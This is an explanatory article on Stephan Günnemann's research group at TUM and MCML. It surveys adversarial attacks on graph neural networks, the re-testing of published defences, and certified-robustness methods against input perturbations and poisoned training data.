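# Stephan Günnemann's research on robust and certified machine learning at TUM and the Munich Center for Machine Learning

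## Attacks on graph neural networks and the re-testing of defences

Stephan Günnemann is Professor of Data Analytics and Machine Learning at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and a principal investigator of the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), a joint initiative of TUM and the Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München. The centre has around 60 professors and over 330 junior researchers, according to Albrecht's *Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML)*. Günnemann's group works on the reliability of machine learning and on data whose items depend on one another, such as networks and time series. According to TUM, the group aims to develop methods that automatically handle errors, corruption and shifts in the data, so that people can rely on the resulting models even in sensitive applications.

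Much of this work concerns graphs. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as scientific papers joined by citations or people joined by friendships. Each node may have attributes, such as the words in a paper's abstract. In node classification, a model is given the classes of a few nodes, such as the topics of some papers, and must predict the rest. Edges help because they mostly join nodes of the same class, a tendency known as homophily. Attackers can also exploit them, since anyone can create a fake account on a social network or befriend strangers there.

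### How one edge can change a prediction

A graph neural network (GNN) works in layers, and each layer mixes a node's numbers with those of its neighbours. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), the standard design in this literature, one layer computes

H' = σ(ÂHW)

H is a table with one row of numbers per node, which in the first layer are the node's attributes. W holds the weights that training adjusts. Â encodes the edges. Its entry for nodes u and v is 1/√(d_u·d_v) if an edge joins them or if u and v are the same node, and 0 otherwise, where d_u is the number of u's neighbours plus one. Multiplying by Â replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. The function σ then usually sets negative numbers to zero. With two layers, a node's prediction depends on every node within two steps of it.

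A simple example shows how adding one edge can change a node's class. Suppose a model classifies a node by the sign of the average score over the node and its neighbours. The node scores 0.2 and its two neighbours score 0.6 and −0.1, so the average is 0.23 and the class is positive. An attacker then adds an edge to a node that scores −0.9. The average falls to −0.05 and the class flips, although the attacker changed none of the original scores. If the node had started with ten neighbours and the same average, one such edge would have lowered the average only to about 0.14, and the attacker would have needed three to flip the class. This difference matters because most nodes in real graphs have few neighbours.

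In a test-time attack, the attacker changes the graph after training has ended. In poisoning, the change comes first and the model learns from the altered data, so the attacker has to anticipate the result of training:

maximise L_attack(θ*, G') over permitted graphs G', where θ* minimises L_train(θ, G')

L_attack measures how badly the trained model performs, and θ are its weights. "Permitted" usually means that G' differs from the original graph in at most Δ places, where Δ is the attacker's budget. Even a tiny budget allows too many options to try them all. A graph of 2,810 nodes has about 3.9 million possible edges, so there are nearly 8 trillion ways to choose just two to add or remove.

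### Nettack

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, an algorithm that looks for changes to a graph that make a GNN misclassify one chosen node. To avoid optimising the GNN's weights again for each candidate change, Nettack uses a simpler stand-in model. Removing the nonlinear activation σ from a two-layer GCN allows its two weight matrices to be merged into one matrix, W. The class scores for all nodes are then Â²XW, where Â is the normalised adjacency matrix and X holds the node attributes. The attacker trains this linear model once, on the clean graph, and keeps W fixed.

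The search is greedy. At each step, the algorithm computes, for each permitted edge or attribute change, how far the highest-scoring wrong class would lead the current class at the target node. It makes the change with the largest lead and repeats until the budget runs out. This is fast because flipping one edge affects only a few entries of Â², and the researchers derived a formula that updates each entry in constant time. They then trained a real GCN, which the attack had never used, on the altered graph, so their main results measure poisoning.

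Two further rules were meant to keep the changes unnoticeable. The first protects the distribution of degrees (a node's degree is its number of edges). The algorithm uses a statistical test to compare the distributions before and after an edge change, and rejects any change that makes them distinguishable. The second rule allows a new word in a paper only if it commonly occurs alongside words already there. With this rule, the algorithm inserted words like "bayesian" and "inference" into papers on neural networks, whereas without it the algorithm inserted "david".

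The experiments used two citation networks, Cora-ML (2,810 papers) and Citeseer (2,110), and PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs. Each of five random splits had 40 target nodes that the stand-in model had classified correctly, some easily and some narrowly. The number of changes allowed for each target was its degree plus two. The table gives the share of targets that a retrained GCN still classified correctly.

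| | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Random edges to nodes of other classes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, changing only five neighbours | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Nettack, changing the target itself | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Direct attacks succeeded almost every time. They also worked against DeepWalk, a method that learns from the edges alone, reducing the share of targets classified correctly on Cora-ML from 0.82 to 0.02. Indirect attacks were much weaker, and on PolBlogs they did far less damage than adding random edges. However, the budget is generous, since a paper with two citations may undergo four changes, enough to replace its whole neighbourhood.

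The paper won the best research paper award at the 2018 KDD conference on data mining. Hanjun Dai and colleagues published an independent attack the same year, which used reinforcement learning to choose the changes. *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018), a survey, treats the two as concurrent, but Zügner and colleagues say that theirs came first and that Dai's team did not study poisoning or add edges in its attacks on node classification. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) still includes Nettack among the attacks it compares.

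### Poisoning whole graphs, and larger ones

Nettack targets one node at a time. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced a method, now known as Metattack, that aims to lower accuracy across the whole graph. It trains a stand-in model for 100 steps, then differentiates back through all of them to estimate how adding or removing each possible edge would affect the model's error after training. The algorithm makes the most harmful change, retrains and repeats. Changing 5% of the edges raised the error of a GCN from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML and from 6.4% to 22.5% on PolBlogs. On Citeseer, the poisoned GCN did worse than a simple classifier that ignores the edges. A further test showed that the damage was in the learned weights. Weights from clean training still reached 83% accuracy on a heavily poisoned Cora-ML graph, against 85%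 on the clean one, while weights from poisoned training reached only about 50% even on the clean graph.

These graphs are tiny. The older methods could not handle much larger ones because they store a number for every possible edge, which would take up 49 petabytes for a graph of 111 million papers. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) kept only a random block of candidate edges in memory, improved it by gradient steps, discarded the unpromising edges and drew replacements. This let them attack single nodes in the 111-million-node graph and whole graphs of up to 2.5 million nodes. On Products, a graph of 2.4 million nodes, changing roughly 2% of the edges pushed accuracy below 60%, about the level of a network that ignores edges. They also proposed a defence, the Soft Median, which gives little weight to neighbours whose values lie far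 from the median. On the largest graph, with an attack budget of a quarter of the target node's edges, it cut the attacker's success rate from around 90% to 30%. They warned, however, that a defence like theirs can give a false sense of robustness.

### Seven defences, tested again

By then dozens of papers had proposed defences, most with encouraging results. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 49 of them and found that almost none had been tested against an attacker who knew about the defence. The usual test was non-adaptive. Researchers ran Nettack or Metattack against an ordinary GCN and then fed the resulting graph to the defended model. An adaptive attack targets the defence itself, with full knowledge of how it works. In image research, adaptive attacks had already broken a long series of published defences.

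The authors chose seven popular defences before running any experiment, and tuned each one's settings in its favour. Three of the seven clean the graph:

- Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes with too few attributes in common. An attacker can respond by adding only edges that pass the filter, and a first working attack took about half an hour to write.
- SVD-GCN keeps only the dominant patterns in the table of edges (a low-rank approximation), because Nettack's changes tend to fall outside them. The approximation also makes gradients unstable, so ordinary gradient attacks fail for reasons that have little to do with real robustness. The authors replaced it, for the purposes of the search only, with a smooth formula that favours edges likely to survive the cleaning. This took three days and broke the defence completely: on Cora-ML, accuracy fell below 24% with only 2% of the edges changed.
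- ProGNN learns a cleaned graph together with the model's weights. Breaking it took a collection of tricks, among them dropping an expensive term from the training objective during the search and starting from a graph that already fooled a plain GCN.

GRAND changes the training instead, by randomly blanking out attributes and rewarding consistent predictions. The remaining three defences change the network's architecture. GNNGuard gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes. RGCN represents nodes as probability distributions and gives less weight to uncertain values. The third, Soft-Median-GDC, was developed by the Munich group. The strongest attacks on GRAND, GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC deleted an unusually large share of edges, whereas SVD-GCN was most vulnerable to new edges to well-connected nodes. A fixed set of attacked graphs is unlikely to expose both weaknesses.

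Mujkanovic and colleagues compared results across budgets by plotting accuracy against the number of changes and measuring the area under the curve. For attacks on the whole graph, they counted only the part where the model still beat a network that ignores edges, since past that point the best defence is to ignore the edges. Adaptive attacks reduced this measure by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN under attacks on the whole graph, and most of the others made no meaningful difference. GRAND and the group's own method kept an advantage in some settings, but it was smaller than the original papers had reported.

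The 40% figure compares the new attacks with the researchers' own non-adaptive ones, which were already somewhat stronger than the usual kind, so it probably understates how far the published figures were off. Nearly all the evidence comes from two datasets, Cora-ML and Citeseer, because most of the defences cannot run on much larger graphs, and the ranking of the defences differed between the two. Another objection is that no real attacker knows a model this well. The researchers accept that non-adaptive attacks matter for practical security, but they put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a defence works. That seems right to me for research papers, which usually make claims about the worst case. Even when a strong attack fails, a better one may exist, and only a mathematical guarantee, or certificate, can rule that out.

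### When the right answer changes

In all these tests, a changed prediction counts as a failure. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, questioned that assumption, and with it much of their own group's earlier work. A person can see that a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but nobody can check a graph of thousands of nodes by eye, and a few edges may hold most of the graph's information about a node. In the toy example, two of the node's three neighbours score negative after the attack, so the new class may be the better guess. Nettack's degree test does little to rule out such cases, because swapping the endpoints of edges can rewire an entire graph without changing any node's degree.

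To find out how often this happens, the researchers built synthetic graphs for which they could calculate the best possible answer. Each graph has 1,000 nodes, and a coin flip assigns each node to one of two classes. A node's attributes are drawn from a bell curve whose centre depends on its class. Two nodes share an edge with probability 0.63% if they belong to the same class and 0.15% if they don't, so a typical node has about three neighbours of its own class and fewer than one of the other. Because every probability is known, the researchers could calculate the most probable class of any node given the whole graph, before and after an attack. A model is *over-robust* at a node if it starts with the right answer and keeps it after a change that makes the other class more probable.

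Such changes were common in experiments that varied how much the attributes reveal about a node's class. In one intermediate case, the best classifier reached 68.4% accuracy from attributes alone and 91.7% with the edges. Adding a single edge in that case changed the most probable class of 9.1% of the nodes, and adding three changed it for 46.8%. With the budget from the Nettack experiments, a node's degree plus two, the figure was 99.4%. That last figure fell to 9.1% only when the attributes alone nearly determined the class.

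A model that never changes its answer would pass every conventional robustness test on these graphs but would often be wrong. Real GNNs had a milder form of this fault. When the attacker could change as many edges as the node had, and the node attributes revealed little about the class, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness against a weak attack lay beyond the point where the best answer had changed. Against Nettack, the share was 11.4%. Adding label propagation, a simple method that spreads the known classes along the edges, lowered the first figure to 20.9% without reducing accuracy. The paper also proves that for a newly added node, accuracy and robustness in this corrected sense do not conflict, because the best possible classifier achieves both.

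How much this undermines the earlier results depends on what one means by the true class. In the synthetic graphs, the coin flip sets a node's class before the edges are drawn, so an attacker who adds edges changes which class the evidence supports but not the original class. Likewise, false citations don't change what a paper is about. For the victim of a fraud, the prediction is still wrong and the attack still did harm. But the argument does establish that no model given only the altered graph could have avoided the error without also misjudging honest nodes that look the same. For real graphs the evidence is indirect, because nobody can calculate the best answer for them. On Cora-ML, the typical node with one edge kept its predicted class through more than ten added edges, which the researchers interpret as a likely sign of over-robustness. They also found that strong attacks rank models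 in the same order under either definition, while weak attacks may not. The case for adaptive testing therefore still holds, but the size of any robustness score should be interpreted with more care.

### Training against attacks

The re-test had left out one well-known defence, adversarial training, in which an attack searches during training for the most harmful permitted changes and the model learns to answer correctly despite them. The method is standard for images, but Mujkanovic and colleagues considered it an unsolved problem for changes to a graph's edges, because the reported gains seemed to come from the addition of self-training, which uses a model's own predictions for unlabelled nodes as extra training labels.

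In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023), Gosch, Geisler, Sturm and colleagues traced much of the problem to how earlier studies had set up their tests. Those studies trained on the complete graph, including the test nodes and their clean edges, and then attacked that same graph. This lets a model achieve perfect robustness by memorising the clean graph and ignoring whatever arrives at test time. Self-training also encourages memorisation, because it uses predictions made for the test nodes before any attack. The new study added the test nodes only after training, so memorisation no longer helped. It also used networks that can learn how far information should travel along the edges, and an attack that limits changes at each node as well as across the whole graph, which partly addresses the concern about rewired neighbourhoods. Under these conditions adversarial training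 did improve robustness, and Gosch and colleagues ranked it among the best defences available.

The group has since studied graph transformers, a newer type of model that uses attention (learned weights for how strongly nodes influence one another) and describes each node's place in the graph with extra numbers called positional encodings. These encodings are hard to attack with gradients because they do not change smoothly as edges change. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in October 2025) devised smooth approximations for three common kinds of encoding, based on random walks, distances and the graph's spectrum, and used them to build adaptive attacks on five models. The models proved "catastrophically fragile" in many settings and sturdier in others. With ordinary training, neither graph transformers nor older GNNs were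 more robust overall. With adversarial training, the transformers' greater flexibility gave them the potential to become significantly more robust than GNNs with a fixed way of combining neighbours.

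## Guarantees against changes to a model's input

A certificate is a proof that no change within the threat model (the changes an attacker is assumed able to make) alters a given prediction. It covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet, whereas several of the seven re-tested defences failed against new attacks.

### The worst-case margin

A classifier gives every class a score and predicts the class with the highest. The margin is the lead of the predicted class y* over some other class y, and a certificate concerns the smallest value this lead can take:

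m(y) = minimum, over permitted graphs G', of [score of y* on G' − score of y on G']

If m(y) is positive for every other class y, no attacker within the threat model can change the prediction.

The node from the earlier example averages its own score of 0.2 with its neighbours' 0.6 and −0.1. Suppose that no node the attacker can connect to it scores below −0.6. One new edge then leaves an average of at least (0.7 − 0.6)/4 = 0.025, so the class stays positive and the node has a certificate for a budget of one. Two new edges could bring the average down to (0.7 − 1.2)/5 = −0.1, so the node has no certificate for a budget of two. This doesn't mean that an attack exists. If the lowest score among the available nodes is −0.3, the average after two additions is still at least 0.02, and the proof failed only because −0.6 was a cautious bound. Most certificates share this weakness, since finding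 the exact minimum usually takes too long and researchers compute a quicker lower bound instead.

### Changed attributes

Zügner and Günnemann (2019) published the first certificates for GNNs in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*. Their attacker may add or remove words in the target paper and in papers within two steps of it, but may not change the edges. The attacker can make at most Q changes in total, with a smaller limit per paper. With the edges fixed, a GCN would be a linear function of the attributes without its activation σ, which here is a rectified linear unit (ReLU).

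For each such unit, they calculate a lower limit R and an upper limit S on the input x that can reach it under any permitted change. If R and S have the same sign, the unit behaves linearly and needs no approximation. If R is negative and S is positive, they no longer require the output h to equal the larger of x and 0, and demand only that

h ≥ 0, h ≥ x and h ≤ S(x − R)/(S − R)

These conditions enclose a triangle that contains the true curve. With R = −1 and S = 3, the original unit outputs 0 for an input of 0, but the relaxed unit may output anything from 0 to 0.75. An attacker has more freedom in the relaxed problem than in the real one, so the smallest relaxed margin is never above the true minimum. Zügner and Günnemann also let words be fractionally present. This doesn't loosen the bound further, because they proved that the relaxed problem always has a best solution in which every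 word is either fully present or absent.

The remaining problem is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are all linear. Every linear program has a companion problem, its dual, and any permitted solution of the dual, even a poor one, gives a lower bound on the original minimum. Plugging a default value into the dual is therefore enough, and certifying a node then takes about as much computation as running the network once per class. On Citeseer, this shortcut lowered the average number of certifiable changes by only 0.18. The dual solution also suggests specific words to change. If changing them flips the real network's prediction, the node is provably vulnerable. At most 30% of nodes were neither certified robust nor proven vulnerable at any budget.

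Because the bound is differentiable, it can also guide training. The researchers added a penalty for any node whose guaranteed margin falls below a target. For unlabelled nodes, they used a lower target and the network's own prediction in place of the label. The table shows the share of nodes with a certificate against 12 word changes. PubMed is a citation network of 19,717 papers.

| | Ordinary training | Robust training | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, before and after |
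|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 17% | 76% | 67%, 68% |
| Cora-ML | 54% | 91% | 83%, 83% |
| PubMed | 15% | 63% | 86%, 86% |

The gain is large and comes with little loss of accuracy, except on PubMed's labelled nodes, where accuracy fell from 99% to 90%. However, a certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. On Citeseer, the robustly trained network classified about 71% of all nodes correctly, including the labelled ones, but 76% had a certificate, so some certified predictions must be wrong.

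### Changed edges

Edges are harder to handle, because a new edge also changes how much weight a node gives to its existing neighbours. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, got around this by choosing models in which the edges have a simpler effect. A neural network first scores each node from its own attributes alone. The final score of a node t is then a weighted average of all these scores, with weights from personalised PageRank, a relative of the method Google used to rank web pages. Imagine a walker who starts at t, follows a random outgoing edge with probability α, and otherwise jumps back to t. The weight π_t(v) is the share of time the walker spends at node v. The margin becomes

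margin at t = Σ_v π_t(v) × (score of y* at v − score of y at v)

An attacker who rewires the graph steers the walker towards nodes that favour the wrong class. The existing theory of Markov decision processes covers such problems. In these processes, an agent chooses an action in each state, the action determines the probabilities of the next state, and each state gives a reward. Here the states are nodes, the action is a choice of outgoing edges, and the reward at a node is how far the wrong class leads there.

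Policy iteration solves this problem. It starts from any permitted graph and computes the walker's long-run reward from each node. At every node it flips the edges that would raise this reward most, within that node's budget, and repeats until no flip helps. If the budget limits only the changes per node, the procedure finds the exact minimum in polynomial time, and the result for every node is either a certificate or a working attack. The worst graph is the same wherever the walker starts, so one run for each pair of classes covers all the nodes.

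A limit on the total number of changes makes the problem harder, because each change made at one node leaves one fewer for the others. Bojchevski and Günnemann proved that the problem with this limit is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They therefore relaxed it to a linear program, which gives a lower bound rather than an exact solution.

Policy iteration took only seconds with as many as 10,000 changeable edges. Far more nodes were certified when the attacker could only remove edges than when it could also add them. Lowering α, which keeps the random walker closer to its starting node, made predictions more robust and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%. However, the budgets were strict for nodes with few edges. The attacker could make up to d − 11 + s changes at a node with d edges, where s is the strength of the attack. At s = 6, one of the settings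 tested, it could not change any outgoing edge of a node with five or fewer. Nettack had allowed d + 2 changes.

### Votes over random copies

Both of these certificates rely on the inner workings of a particular type of model, whereas randomised smoothing treats the model as a black box. It makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each and predicts the class that the model outputs most often. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann were the first to apply it to GNNs, in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020).

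A simple example shows why voting gives a guarantee. Suppose the random changes delete each edge with probability 0.8 and never add any, and the classifier assigns 95% of the copies to the same class. If an attacker adds one edge, the noise deletes it in 80% of the copies, which then look exactly like copies of the clean graph. At least 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of all copies therefore still get that class. With two added edges, the minimum is 61%. With three, it drops to 49%, which is not a majority, so the certificate fails.

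When the noise can also add edges, the bound is harder to compute. The researchers look for the worst classifier, the one that has the same share of votes on the clean input and loses the most votes on the altered one. For r_a additions and r_d deletions, they find it by checking r_a + r_d + 1 cases, whatever the size of the graph. In an earlier method, the number of cases grew with the square of the input's size. The two methods certified the same share of ImageNet photographs, but the new one computed the bound in 2.5 milliseconds, while the earlier one took four days.

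Earlier methods also flipped every entry of the data with the same probability, which adds far too many edges to a graph because nearly all possible edges are absent. On Cora-ML, where the average node has six edges, a flip probability of 1% would add about 79,000 random edges, or 28 per node. A much smaller probability would preserve the graph but give almost no guarantee. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore set separate probabilities for adding and deleting. They measured the effect on Cora-ML's attributes, which are also sparse because each paper lacks most of the words. The table gives the largest number of changes they could certify, averaged over nodes.

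| Probability of adding | Probability of deleting | Certified deletions | Certified additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The last row uses the same noise as the simple case above. Even a unanimous vote could not certify four additions there, because 0.8⁴ is only 0.41.

The method works for any GNN, but its guarantees are limited. Nobody can compute the exact shares of the vote, so the researchers estimated them from a million copies, and each certificate holds with 99% confidence instead of certainty. The certificate also covers the result of the vote, not the original network's single answer. The guarantees against changes to edges were weak, especially against added edges. The researchers concluded that none of the three GNNs they tested was really robust.

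Wang, Jia and colleagues at Duke University developed a similar certificate for edges in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2021). They used a single flip probability and proved that their result is tight, meaning that no certificate based only on the vote shares could cover more changes under the same noise. On Cora, a GCN reached a certified accuracy of 55% against five added or deleted edges and 49% against fifteen. Cora's nodes have about four edges on average, so fifteen changes are more than enough to replace a typical neighbourhood, which takes four deletions and four additions.

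Going beyond that limit requires some knowledge of the model. In message-interception smoothing (2022), the Munich group randomly blocked messages between nodes and calculated how likely a message from an attacker's node was to reach the target. This gives guarantees against attackers who can arbitrarily change the attributes of the nodes they control. In 2023 the group extended certificates to tasks with symmetries, such as predicting the forces on the atoms of a molecule. If the molecule rotates, the forces should rotate with it, so the group redefined robustness to allow for changes that the task requires.

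### One attacker, one graph

The certificates so far deal with one node at a time. Counting the certified nodes underestimates how many predictions survive an attack on the whole graph, because it lets the attacker use a different altered graph against each node. For example, suppose ten papers are far apart in the graph, and it takes three changes near a paper to flip its prediction. None of the papers has a certificate against an attacker who can make ten changes, but those ten changes can flip at most three of the predictions, so at least seven survive.

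Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, turned this reasoning into an optimisation problem. Let b_m be the number of changes at node m, B the total budget, and p_n the smallest number of changes for which node n has no certificate. The variable t_n is 1 if the attacker may have flipped node n and 0 otherwise. The attacker's best result is then at most

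the maximum of Σ_n t_n, subject to Σ_m b_m ≤ B and, for every n, Σ_{m within reach of n} b_m ≥ p_n·t_n

In a two-layer GNN, "within reach" means within two steps. Allowing fractional values makes the problem much faster to solve and can only help the attacker, so the guarantee remains valid. The p_n can come from any single-node certificate.

On Citeseer, with randomised smoothing supplying the p_n, the average certifiable radius for deleted attributes rose from 7.18 to 351.73. For added attributes, with Zügner and Günnemann's certificate, it rose from 17.12 to 971.36. A small group of nodes that stays certified at enormous budgets can raise these figures a lot, because the radius is an average over budgets, each weighted by the share of nodes still certified. The changes are also spread over a graph of 2,110 papers. A simpler measure, the largest number of deleted attributes at which half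 the nodes kept their guarantee, rose from 6 to 39 on Cora-ML.

The advantage disappears when the attacker can add edges, because a new edge can bring any node within reach of any other. Schuchardt and colleagues regard added edges as less relevant in practice, but Bojchevski and colleagues had argued that in many applications adding edges is easier for an attacker than removing them. Fake accounts on social networks suggest they were right. They also pointed out that a certificate against deletions is still useful if an attacker has already added edges, because the clean graph then differs from the attacked one only by deletions. The certificate proves that the model would have made the same prediction on the clean graph.

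### Exact verifiers

Other researchers have pursued exact answers for ordinary GNNs. SCIP-MPNN, which Hojny and colleagues introduced in 2024, handles deleted edges in networks that add up their neighbours' values. GNNev, from a team at Oxford, also covers networks that take the mean or the maximum, and allows changed attributes and added edges. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) describes how GNNev translates the network and the attacker's options into constraints, then uses a solver to check whether any permitted change would alter the predicted class. GNNev begins with the last layer alone and adds earlier layers, with their many extra nodes, only if the result is still undecided.

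With two edge deletions allowed, GNNev determined whether the prediction for each node was robust within 40 seconds on Cora and 120 seconds on Citeseer, and in most cases it was faster than SCIP-MPNN. On an Amazon fraud-detection dataset, changing only the length of a username, within a range of 1 to 10, flipped 29.1% of the predictions of a network that averages information from neighbouring nodes. Computing time grows quickly with the number of edges the attacker may change, so Liu and colleagues had to limit added edges to a chosen list of candidates, and the results are exact only for that list. They report that a newer verifier, RobLight, is faster than GNNev but handles only changes to edges.

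| | Models | Changes | Strength of the guarantee | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zügner and Günnemann | GCNs and similar networks | Attributes | Lower bound, some nodes undecided | 19,717 nodes |
| Bojchevski and Günnemann | PageRank-based models | Edges | Exact for budgets per node, otherwise a lower bound | 19,717 nodes |
| Bojchevski and colleagues | Any, after smoothing | Attributes, edges or both | 99% confidence | 19,717 nodes |
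| Liu and colleagues | GNNs using sum, mean or maximum | Attributes, listed edges | Exact, if the solver finishes in time | 1,000 nodes sampled from each of two fraud datasets |

The percentages from these studies are not directly comparable because the studies use different models and budgets. All the methods were tested at modest scale. The Munich group has attacked single nodes in a graph of 111 million papers, more than 5,000 times the size of the largest graph on which it tested these certificates.

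### Attacks outside the threat model

A certificate holds only for the changes that its threat model permits, although Bojchevski and colleagues call certificates "by definition unbreakable". The certificate in the toy example assumed that no available node scores below −0.6, but the original attack on that node used one that scores −0.9, so that attack would succeed even though the proof is correct. Similarly, a certificate for changed words doesn't protect against new citations, and one for edges between existing nodes doesn't protect against somebody who registers new accounts.

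Critics are right that such a proof does not establish security, but its assumptions are explicit, which makes it easier to judge whether they are realistic. A fraud investigator who could never design an attack can still say whether ten new links to an account are plausible. Showing that an uncertified defence is weak, by contrast, requires a successful attack, which took experts days to develop for some of the seven defences. A larger certified budget is not always better, since a model is over-robust if it keeps its prediction when the changed input supports a different one. All of these certificates assume that the trained weights are fixed, so they do not protect against an attacker who manipulates the training data.

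## Guarantees against poisoned training data

Poisoned data change a model's weights, so a proof has to cover training as well as a single pass through the trained network. The smallest lead of the predicted class y* over another class y is then

m(y) = minimum, over permitted datasets D', of [score of y* − score of y], using the weights that training on D' produces

Metattack estimated how each change to the data would affect training. An estimate is good enough for attackers, who can retrain the model and see whether the attack worked. But a proof of robustness has to hold for every dataset the attacker is allowed to produce, and there are far too many to train a model on each one.

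Sosnin and colleagues (2025) calculate an upper and a lower limit for every weight after each training step, much as Zügner and Günnemann did for the units of a trained network. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) object that within a few iterations the limits become too wide to prove anything, especially with more than two classes. Günnemann's group has mostly used methods that don't follow the training step by step. It has used models whose training has an exact mathematical description, or split the data so that each poisoned item affects only a small part of the model.

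In August 2026 the German technology magazine t3n featured Günnemann in an article on data poisoning. According to MCML's *Stephan Günnemann Featured in t3n on Data Poisoning and AI Security* (2026), he pointed out that attackers could use it to pursue political influence or economic advantage. The article discussed recommendation services as one target, and why such attacks are hard to detect. A certificate holds even if nobody detects the attack, as long as the attacker has poisoned no more items than it allows.

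### Networks of infinite width

The exact certificates rely on a known result about very wide networks. For two inputs i and j, the neural tangent kernel Q(i, j) measures how strongly a training step on one would move the network's output on the other. Formally, it is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights, averaged over random starting weights. An infinitely wide network trained with a soft-margin loss makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM), an older and much simpler type of classifier, that uses this kernel as its measure of similarity. With two classes, written as labels y of +1 and −1, the prediction for a test item t is

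sign of Σ_i α_i · y_i · Q(t, i)

Training only has to find the α_i, which lie between 0 and a constant C and set how much each training example counts. This problem is convex, and its solutions are exactly the points that satisfy a known set of equations and inequalities, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. The researchers can therefore add these conditions to the attacker's problem as constraints. A solver then chooses the poisoned labels and the α_i together, and the constraints ensure that training on those labels would produce those α_i. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables, such as whether to flip a label, must be whole numbers. Solving it shows exactly whether an attack within the budget exists.

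Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues developed this approach in 2025 for poisoned node attributes, and Sabanayagam and colleagues extended it to flipped labels the same year as LabelCert. Both certificates are exact only for infinite width. For a real network whose narrowest layer has w units, the outputs differ from those of the SVM by an amount that shrinks like ln(w)/√w, with a probability that approaches one as w grows. Widening that layer from 1,000 to 1,000,000 units reduces the bound only about sixteenfold. Solving the program can also take exponential time. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, put LabelCert's limit at 100 to 200 training labels in their main discussion and at only 20 to 40 in a direct comparison.

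Mohgaonkar and colleagues removed this second limit with a method called ScaLabelCert. They proved that if C is small enough, specifically if

C · Σ_j |Q(i, j)| ≤ 1 for every training example i,

then training sets every α_i to C whatever the labels are. Under this condition, raising any α_i always lowers the training loss or leaves it unchanged, so they all end up at the maximum. The constant C then drops out of the prediction, which becomes a vote of the training labels weighted by similarity to the test item.

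The worst attack on such a vote can be found by sorting the training examples by their contribution to the predicted class's score and flipping labels from the largest contribution down. Suppose five examples contribute 4, 3, 2, 2 and −1, for a total of 10. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so flipping the largest leaves 10 − 8 = 2 and the prediction holds. Flipping the two largest leaves 10 − 14 = −4, which changes the prediction. The exact certificate therefore covers one flip. A similar argument gives an exact certificate for a single model with many classes.

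This made exact certificates possible for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images in ten classes. Some correct predictions were guaranteed to hold even with 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the data. The small C limits the choice of model, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that accuracy remained competitive. A bigger limitation is that the certified network was in effect a linear classifier on ready-made features. It had one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation, and the images first passed through a network that other researchers had trained without labels. The proof also assumes that the images are clean.

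### Splitting the data and voting

Levine and Feizi introduced a method in 2021 that works for networks of any width. They split the training data into k parts, train a separate classifier on each and predict the class with the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each item to a part independently of the other items, so one poisoned item can affect only one classifier. Training must be deterministic, so that a classifier whose part is unchanged always makes the same predictions.

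Suppose 80 classifiers cast 50 votes for class A, 22 for B and 8 for C, and A wins ties. An attacker who poisons 14 training items can switch at most 14 classifiers from A to B, which would tie the two classes at 36 votes, so A would still win. With 15 items, B could win 37 to 35. The certificate therefore covers 14 poisoned items, half of A's lead over B. If B won ties, it would cover 13.

With k parts, no certificate of this kind can exceed k/2 items, so it helps to use many parts. With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 parts of 50 images each, the method reaches a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 flipped labels. In 2025 Scholten and Günnemann extended the approach to conformal prediction, which returns a set of classes instead of a single answer. The set is built to contain the right class with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Poisoning can undermine this guarantee, so they developed prediction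 sets that are provably reliable under such attacks.

The voting proof assumes that a single poisoned item can change a classifier's vote, a very cautious assumption for a classifier trained on thousands of images. EnsembleCert, the other method from Mohgaonkar and colleagues, calculates how many label flips each classifier can withstand before it votes for each other class, then finds the fewest flips that could overturn the result. If every classifier in the example took three flips to change its vote, an attacker would need 45 flips instead of 15. Finding this minimum is a version of the knapsack problem, and the researchers showed how to solve this version in polynomial time.

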